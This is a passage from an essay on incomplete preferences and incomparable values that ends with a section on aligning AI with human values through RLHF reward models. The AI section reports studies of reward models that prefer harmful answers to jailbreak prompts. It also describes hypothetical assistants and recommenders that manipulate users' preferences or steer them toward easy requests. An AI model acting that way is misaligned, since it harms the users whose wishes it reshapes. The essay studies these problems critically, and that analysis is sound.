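The choice becomes harder when the chooser does not know what each option will bring. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers preferential gaps, where slightly improving one option doesn't make the chooser prefer it. In Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder*, a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes gets a voucher for a skiing holiday and which gets one for a beach holiday. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box.

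| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Skiing and $1 | Beach and $1 |
| Right box | Beach | Skiing |

The argument for taking the left box compares it with an imaginary third box.

1. The imaginary box holds whatever the left box holds, without the dollar.
2. The left box is better than the imaginary one, because it holds the same holiday and a dollar more however the coin fell.
3. The imaginary box and the right box offer the same holidays with the same chances, so she should be indifferent between them.
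4. She should therefore prefer the left box to the right one.

The opposing argument starts from how the coin actually fell. If it landed heads, she is choosing between skiing with a dollar and the beach, and she has no preference. If it landed tails, she has no preference either. So she knows that she would not prefer the left box if she saw inside both, and it seems odd that rationality should require her to prefer it now. Miriam Schoenfield defends the view that it doesn't, as do Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, while Hare cautiously recommends taking the dollar.

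Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that people should not always adopt the attitudes they would have with full information. Suppose two boxes hold the same prize, and a coin toss determines which one also gets a dollar. The chooser knows she would prefer one of the boxes if she saw inside them, but she should be indifferent until then.

They also compare the reasons for choosing each gamble. Suppose the first gamble makes her a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails, while the second makes her a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, and pays an extra dollar either way. Poetry is more fulfilling, but both gambles give her the same chance of becoming a poet, so fulfilment gives her no reason to prefer either. If lawyers earn $50,000 more, the first gamble pays $49,999 more on heads, and the second pays $50,001 more on tails. The second therefore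 pays a dollar more on average, and nothing she cares about gives her a reason to reject it.

Defenders of the opposing argument may still deny that she should be indifferent between the imaginary box and the right one. Doody explains that, on their view, it matters which outcome goes with which side of the coin because that affects what she can know about how the boxes actually compare. Francis and Gustafsson try to show that this denial extends to other cases. Suppose the colour of a ball decides her prize, with red, green and blue equally likely, and either holiday is better than nothing in every way she cares about.

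| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skiing | Beach | Nothing |
| 2 | Nothing | Beach | Skiing |
| 3 | Beach | Nothing | Skiing |
| 4 | Beach | Skiing | Nothing |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in swapping a holiday with nothing between two equally likely colours. These swaps should not matter to her, since they involve no hard comparison. If indifference is transitive, she is therefore indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give the same result on blue, so she should be able to ignore blue, which leaves a swap of skiing with the beach. Anyone who thinks this swap matters must give up one of the assumptions, perhaps by saying that even swapping a holiday with nothing can matter. That seems hard to accept, so the case for taking the dollar looks stronger.

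### Comparisons that every reasonable weighting supports

When values don't rank the options, someone choosing for other people can't settle the matter by consulting her own will, because they may reasonably ask why her will should decide. For such cases, Sen proposes ranking one option above another when every reasonable way of weighing their merits does so. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines three children who want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, one has no other toys, and one made it. Sen thinks that each has a serious claim and that impartial people may disagree about which is strongest. But they could all agree that giving the flute to any of the three is better than burning it.

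How much this leaves undecided depends on which weightings count as reasonable. Suppose officials compare plans by their effects on health and education, and the two scores are independent and follow the same bell curve. In half of all pairs, one plan is better on both counts, so it ranks higher under every weighting. In the other half, officials have to trade health against education. If reasonable weights on health run from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on education, about 13 per cent of all pairs remain unranked. If any weight from 0 to 1 is reasonable, half remain unranked. With five independent aims and no limit on the weights, only one pair in sixteen can be ranked, because one plan has to be better on all five.

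Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, measured a similar problem among 2,050 Dutch adults. They asked each person to compare her own life with one that had perfect health and social relations but a lower income. Someone who earns €1,800 a month and has a bad back might prefer her own life to the healthier life with €1,000, prefer the healthier life with €1,500, and be unable to rank them in between. Her well-being, measured in income, is then a range from €1,000 to €1,500. About 26 per cent of participants said "Don't know" at least once.

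If one person is better off than another only when their ranges do not overlap, it is still possible to rank about 88 per cent of pairs of people. But a government that wants to help the worst-off tenth needs a complete ranking, and so has to choose a point in each range:

well-being = (1 − α) × bottom of range + α × top of range.

Fewer than half of the people in the worst-off tenth at α = 0 are still there at α = 1. At α = 0, about 65 per cent of the worst-off tenth had said "Don't know", and the group's average income was €1,606. At α = 1, only 20 per cent had said it, and the average income was €1,075. So the apparently cautious policy of using the bottom of each range gives priority to many people because their answers were uncertain. The method exaggerates this effect because the questions stopped at the first "Don't know". Someone who gave that answer to the first question was assigned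 a range from nothing to her full income, although further questions might have narrowed it.

### Counting only choices that people do not reverse

Sen's ranking requires someone to decide which weightings are reasonable. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid this by relying on people's own choices. Roughly, they count option x as better for a person than option y if she never chooses y when x is available, however the choice is presented. If both are available and she chooses x in some settings and y in others, their standard does not rank them.

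Suppose one student in the earlier experiment on arbitrary prices would pay up to $56 for the keyboard after thinking about a high number, but only $16 after a low one. Bernheim and Rangel's standard implies that buying the keyboard for $10 makes her better off and that buying it for $60 makes her worse off. It does not settle whether buying it at a price between $16 and $56 makes her better or worse off. As such reversals in choice become rarer and smaller, the standard approaches the ordinary economic standard, in which a person's choices reveal a single ranking.

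A single mistaken choice can also prevent an observer from ranking two options. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before crossing the road. These visitors would clearly rather wait than be hit by a car, so Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices that people make while misperceiving the facts. This works well for traffic but less well for the keyboard, because the student has not misperceived anything about it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors that hide the consistent preferences of an inner rational agent. If there is no such agent, removing errors may not reveal one true price.

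### One person's gaps and several people's disagreements

A group's difficulty in ranking options may have nothing to do with gaps. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow assumed that everyone has a complete ranking. He proved that, with at least three options, no rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while also meeting three conditions:

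- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

A group can meet the three conditions if it gives up completeness and ranks one option above another only when everyone agrees. But ten people whose rankings are unrelated would agree on only about one pair of options in 512. In the earlier park budget example, the taxpayers, parents and gardeners would not agree on any pair.

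John Harsanyi reached a more hopeful result in 1955 by using cardinal utilities, which Arrow's framework leaves out. As Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, states the theorem, suppose that options are risky, that both individuals and society maximise expected utility, and that society respects unanimous preferences. Society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

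W = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ.

The theorem does not supply the weights θ. Suppose Ann and Ben must choose between a house by the sea and one near their relatives, and that someone has put their utilities on a common scale. The house by the sea is better for Ann by 3 and worse for Ben by 2. With equal weights, it is better overall by 1. If Ben's utility counts double, the house near their relatives is better by 1. Neither Ann nor Ben has a gap in their own preferences, but they still need a fair way to settle their disagreement.

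Now suppose they agree on equal weights, but Ann has a gap, so that the sea is better for her by anything from −1 to 3. The total runs from −3 to 1, and agreeing about fairness will not narrow that range. Only Ben has a preference, but that is not enough reason to let him decide. Ann's gap differs from a tie because, on some acceptable views of her good, she would lose more by moving near the relatives than Ben would gain. Compromise and compensation suit disagreements between people, but Ann's gap is better handled by giving her time, information or the final say.

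Incomparability also causes problems when one chooses for a group under risk. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) shows that, given some background assumptions, incomparability makes two plausible principles conflict. The first is that a gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. The second is that a gamble is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. The paper treats this conflict as an argument against incomparability.

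Francis and Gustafsson instead reject the principle about outcomes. In their example, someone chooses between a certain job, with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, and a gamble with equal chances of two other jobs, one with $100,000 and 55 days and the other with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. If each extra dollar matters as much to her as the last, and so does each extra day, she should prefer the certain job to the gamble, even though she may be unable to rank it against either of the other two jobs.

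### Weighing past and future selves

Changing values create a similar problem within one life. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and proposes that she choose by a weighted average of their utilities. He imagines Aneri, who could become a police officer or a conservation officer. Police work would lead her to value conformity more, while conservation work would lead her to value self-direction more. With invented scores, her choice might look like this:

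| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self in that career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Conservation | 8 | 7 | 8 |

If a woman choosing between conservation and police work counts only her present self, conservation scores higher, by 7 to 6. If she counts her present and future selves equally, police work scores higher, by 8 to 7.5. If she counts her past self equally too, conservation again scores higher, by about 7.7 to 6.3. Pettigrew thinks that past selves can have some claim, for instance if they made sacrifices for a project that the present self could abandon. But someone who gives them too much weight might stay forever in a career she chose at sixteen.

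Aneri can use Pettigrew's approach to think about a choice that will change her, but people may reasonably disagree about the weights. The approach also requires putting the selves' utilities on one scale, which is hard for much the same reason as comparing Ann's gains with Ben's losses. And counting future selves seems to favour any option that would make her easy to please. Following the table literally would mean taking a drug that made her delighted with a life she now considers empty, unless the weights depend on how she came to have her later values.

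*Sour Grapes* (1983), by Jon Elster, examines people who adjust their wants to what they can get. The title comes from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive when they form through a process the person doesn't control. He distinguishes them from preferences that people deliberately cultivate or learn from experience. A woman who moves from a city to a village and comes to prefer it may have learned what village life offers. If she would prefer the city again as soon as she moved back, she has probably just grown used to wherever she lives.

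Hardship can make people's reports of their own well-being misleading. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen describes a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. The widows were badly deprived, so they were unlikely to be so much healthier. Sen attributes the difference to their having learned to expect little.

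Bernheim and Rangel's standard doesn't help if a widow always accepts the smaller meal, because she never reverses her choice. Sen's ranking can include her nutrition as well as her satisfaction, and so count her as worse off. But if officials may dismiss any contentment they find surprising, they could override people who understand their own lives better. Someone who is content with a disability may have found good things in her life that others miss. A less presumptuous policy is to give people real access to the alternatives and see whether their preferences change. If the widow still wanted the smaller meal when nobody would go hungry or think badly of her, hardship would be a less likely explanation for her choice.

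### Limits that remain

Gaps in how values rank options don't imply relativism, the view that what is good depends on the standards of whoever is judging. If neither a career in music nor one in law is better, anyone who says that law is plainly better is mistaken, whatever society she comes from. Two friends who choose different careers may also share all their standards and agree that both careers are better than a life of idleness. Changes in values don't imply relativism either, since Elster's distinction between learning and resignation gives people reason to trust some changes more than others.

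People with partial values can also make some trade-offs. Someone whose weight on creativity lies between 0.4 and 0.6 will give up a point of creativity for more than 1.5 points of security, and will refuse to give it up for less than two-thirds of a point. Only the exchanges in between are unsettled. If reasonable prices for saving a life run from £200,000 to £300,000, a hospital should fund a treatment that saves a life for £100,000 before one that costs £900,000 per life. For a treatment that costs £250,000 per life, its managers have to set a limit. They can publish it and apply it to every patient without claiming that it is the true value of a life.

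## What follows for AI systems meant to serve human values?

A hospital that limits what it will pay to save a life can publish the limit and defend it. Companies that build chatbots also decide how much one value counts against another, but often indirectly, by turning people's judgements into scores.

### One score for each answer

A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. After many such comparisons, the developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. To get from choices to scores, they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model:

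P(rater prefers a to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))),

where u(a) is the score of answer a. This is the Boltzmann model from earlier with β set to 1. If 80 per cent of raters prefer a to b, the scores must differ by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. As with the two careers earlier, an even split gives equal scores, whether the answers are tied, the raters can't rank them or two camps firmly disagree. The split may also come from context, if people want short answers at work and long ones at home. The developers can't tell from the scores which case they have.

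### What pooled comparisons hide

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's data. In its example, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college, and the company asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps Americans with low incomes pay for college. Suppose that 80 per cent of users come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while the other 20 per cent gain 10 from it. The average is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so telling everyone does more good than harm. But the comparisons record only which answer each user prefers, not how much it matters to them. Since 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, including it gets the lower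 score and the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

With more than two answers, the method works like a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each one wins. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and A wins 60 per cent, so B gets the highest score even though most raters prefer A.

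| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A. This result is defensible, since nobody ranks B last. But if the developers had left C out of the data, A would have scored higher than B. The scores therefore break one of Arrow's conditions, that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Raters can also gain by misreporting. If A's supporters pretended to rank B below C, A would win with an average of 60 per cent against 50 for C and 40 for B. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers adopt a voting rule in this way even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

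Siththaranjan and colleagues used data from the AI company Anthropic to test the effect of pooling. Raters had judged some pairs of answers by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer for 52 per cent of the prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 4 per cent, but was no better than chance at telling which of two ordinary answers was more helpful. A model trained on both sets preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent.

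The researchers' remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and to judge the answer by the bottom of the range. In one version, this cut the rate from 25 to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. These figures describe reward models, not finished chatbots. Disagreement between raters, careless answers and conflicting instructions can all widen the range, so its width alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

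### How researchers treat values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined what researchers assume about values when they try to align AI systems with them. They collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential works, and kept the 94 that discussed values more than in passing. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for them, and 53 per cent treated values as static.

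Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Two team members read each paper and agreed about 86 per cent of the time on whether it relied on preferences and 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values. They agreed only 51 per cent of the time, little better than chance, on whether it treated values as static. The sample also favours one approach, because three of the four starting works are about learning from human feedback or preferences. The sample ends in 2024, so it can't show whether practice has changed since.

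Smart and colleagues argue that anyone who uses preference optimisation must believe, at least, that values are individual, static and reducible to one scale. That doesn't follow, because an engineer can use a score as a rough tool without believing that it captures what people value. The researchers who trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions, whom Smart and colleagues quote, wrote that they had matched it to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and colleagues, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Still, if researchers don't say what a score stands for, others will struggle to tell when it fails.

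Smart and colleagues also noticed researchers replacing human raters with language models because they considered people slow, expensive and unreliable. If developers trained those models on pooled judgements, the models may pass on the pooled ranking, which would make the disagreements behind it harder to find.

### Systems that change the people they serve

If a person's values change, someone has to decide which version of them an AI system should serve. The system may also influence the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing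 her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues represent this with a reward function R_θ that depends on the person's state of mind θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The system's actions can change θ. The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which state of mind to use when scoring those actions, and find a fault in each.

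| What scores the system's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The preferences she has at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The preferences she ends up with | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The preferences she starts with | The system may stop her from changing her mind |
| The preferences she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
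| Her preferences at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| Her preferences at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the system is less capable |
| One set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose that set, and the system may still lead her away from it |
| All the preferences she could come to have, each of which must favour the system over its absence or be indifferent | Often only doing nothing passes |

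Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time roughly match the first row. Suppose Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him the first one scores −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores 100. Over three or more steps, the system gets the highest total score by converting him. Learning from human feedback is closer to the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and any flattery in the answer may already have changed their judgement.

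Serving a person's initial preferences also has odd results. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that scores every outcome by his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes.

We can't tell from the mathematics alone that Bob's later preferences shouldn't count because the system manipulated him. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same structure. For instance, the same numbers could describe a child who hates her first clarinet lesson and then comes to love playing. To tell the two cases apart, we have to judge how each person's preferences changed, much as Elster distinguished learning from resignation.

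Carroll and colleagues propose the approach in the last row, which avoids that judgement. A policy π, meaning a rule for how the system acts, passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ,

where EU_θ is expected utility as the person would judge it in state θ. This resembles the earlier representation of incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and it has the same limits. Bob's two states of mind disagree so sharply that only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best behaviour will work in every case. They take some comfort from the fact that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, without having a theory of how to do it.

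### Learning reasons as well as choices

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system should model how people arrive at their preferences. They divide a decision into evaluating, commensurating and deciding. Suppose a woman could stay in a democratic country where she risks severe poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She first evaluates each country by each value separately. She then commensurates, weighing freedom against security as far as she can in her situation, though she may still be unable to rank the countries. Finally, she decides using whatever ranking she has.

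A system that knew she had stayed for the sake of freedom could make a good guess about whether she would still stay if her country abolished elections, but a system that knew only that she had stayed could not. However, three stages are harder to infer than one utility function, and even a utility function cannot be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices alone may provide too little information, and suggest also using what language models have learned about words such as "helpful". They offer the three stages as a description of people, not as a design for AI.

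*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to institutions. A person who uses a social network may want meaningful connection. The recommender system records this as engagement, the company as daily active users and the stock market as quarterly revenue, so what she wanted gets lost. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would record why something matters to people, for example that honesty matters because it enables trust.

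More recently, developers have begun writing principles for AI systems in ordinary language, as in Anthropic's constitutions and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents can include reasons, which a preference ranking cannot. But Edelman and colleagues also object that plain text has no structure that separates values from slogans or governs how to apply a principle to a new case. For example, an AI moderator following a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming one.

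They argue in part that nobody can collect preferences without some theory of values, because a researcher could ask about infinitely many comparisons. To find out whether a man values integrity, she might ask whether he would keep a promise under pressure, but she must already understand integrity to know that this is a good question.

A thick model also has to separate values from fads, addictions and social pressure, and people disagree about where to draw those lines. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say. The comparison fits compulsive scrolling, which many users would disown, better than it fits a daughter's decision to give up a career to look after her parents, which some people would attribute to her values and others to social pressure. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still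 mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

### Standards for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question what raters' choices measure. Raters usually judge something like how well a reply follows the instructions, which shows whether they think the system does its job well but reveals little about what they want from life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think developers should aim openly at standards for each role an AI system fills, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant.

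If the person choosing between music and law asked such an assistant for advice, it could tell her that the dull clerical job is worse than either, explain how the two lives differ, and leave the decision to her. Chang likewise favours AI systems that consult people at hard choices, since a system that picks for someone without asking takes away her chance to commit herself. But an assistant that asked about every preferential gap would be tiresome, since few people want to deliberate about trivial choices such as the font of a shopping list. Developers therefore have to judge which gaps matter enough to ask about.

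Gaps might also be useful in the AI system's own preferences. An assistant trained to maximise its total score across many contexts has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving it a complete ranking of outcomes within any fixed series of contexts, but no ranking of one series against another. It would do each task as well as it could, without a consistent tendency to influence which tasks people gave it. The researchers say it remains unclear how to build such an assistant at scale.

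### Who negotiates the standards?

Developers and their raters now often set the standards, without always saying whom they represent. Smart and colleagues found that 91 per cent of the papers did not specify a group of people whose values an AI should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes give some people more say than others. For example, if most users want a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, the copyright holders might still have a veto. The people most exposed to a kind of harm might also have more influence over what counts as harmful. But before such a negotiation can start, somebody has to decide who gets a veto and who counts as exposed.

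The parties may also fail to agree, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several ways to handle this. If one person's use of an AI hardly affects anyone else, each person can have a system that follows her own standards. This would suit a study assistant better than a self-driving car. If a system could seriously harm others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards. Developers could also use the standards that people would hypothetically agree on. This shares a difficulty with extrapolated volition, because the predicted agreement may depend on how developers imagine the discussion.

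Negotiated standards can have gaps too. The experiment with jailbreaks showed how two standards for an assistant, helpfulness and harmlessness, can conflict. For example, telling someone which household chemicals are dangerous to mix could help them protect their family or harm someone else. An agreement that assistants should be both helpful and harmless doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable for how much help.

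Even so, negotiators have less to settle than someone who wants to rank every outcome. People who disagree about most of morality can agree that a chatbot should not help a poisoner, just as Sen's impartial judges could agree not to burn the flute. Developers can also test how a trained system combines people's views. An and Du suggest basing these tests on conditions from voting theory, such as the requirement to treat all voters alike.

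If Raz is right about practices, the standard for a good AI assistant may still be partly open, because people have used such assistants widely for only a few years. Developers who ask what users expect of an assistant would then be helping to create the standard they are trying to learn.

### When one score is good enough

Critics of single scores accept that such scores often work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think one is reasonable for bounded tasks such as buying groceries, planning a journey or solving maths homework. Shoppers are usually willing to trade price against quality, and a system that only does the shopping can't do much damage if it slightly misjudges how much more they would pay for better quality.

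Pooling can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank answers by average utility if hidden context adds random variation that is independent and identically distributed across answers, and if that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Tired or distracted raters therefore need not distort the ranking, provided their tiredness or distraction affects all answers alike. In the Pell Grant example, the variation is not the same for every answer, because information about the grant matters far more to one group than to the other, which may not be true of most other answers.

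A score can work even for one person whose values have gaps. It can fit all the preferences she has, as the fixed weight of 0.5 on creativity did, but it also adds some that she doesn't have.

A more cautious design considers many possible reward functions. Suppose an assistant thinks the chooser's weight on creativity is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Music and law then both have an expected score of 6.5. If the assistant asks her and learns the weight, it can recommend a career that scores 7. This is a good way to handle ignorance, but it assumes that she has an exact weight to report. If she doesn't, the assistant may mistake an arbitrary reply for a fact about her. And if it simply averages over the possible weights, it is again using a single weight, 0.5.

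The strongest practical argument for scores is that a system has to act. A chatbot must give some reply, and refusing to answer is also a choice with consequences. But it only needs a reply that is maximal in Sen's sense, meaning that no other is better, and finding one doesn't require a complete ranking. Developers could use one score to select a reply and several others to check it. If the scores disagreed about something important, the system could tell the user that its recommendation depends on how she weighs the values involved. People don't need this warning when a system recommends a playlist, but a patient waiting for a kidney has a much stronger claim to know that someone chose the weights.
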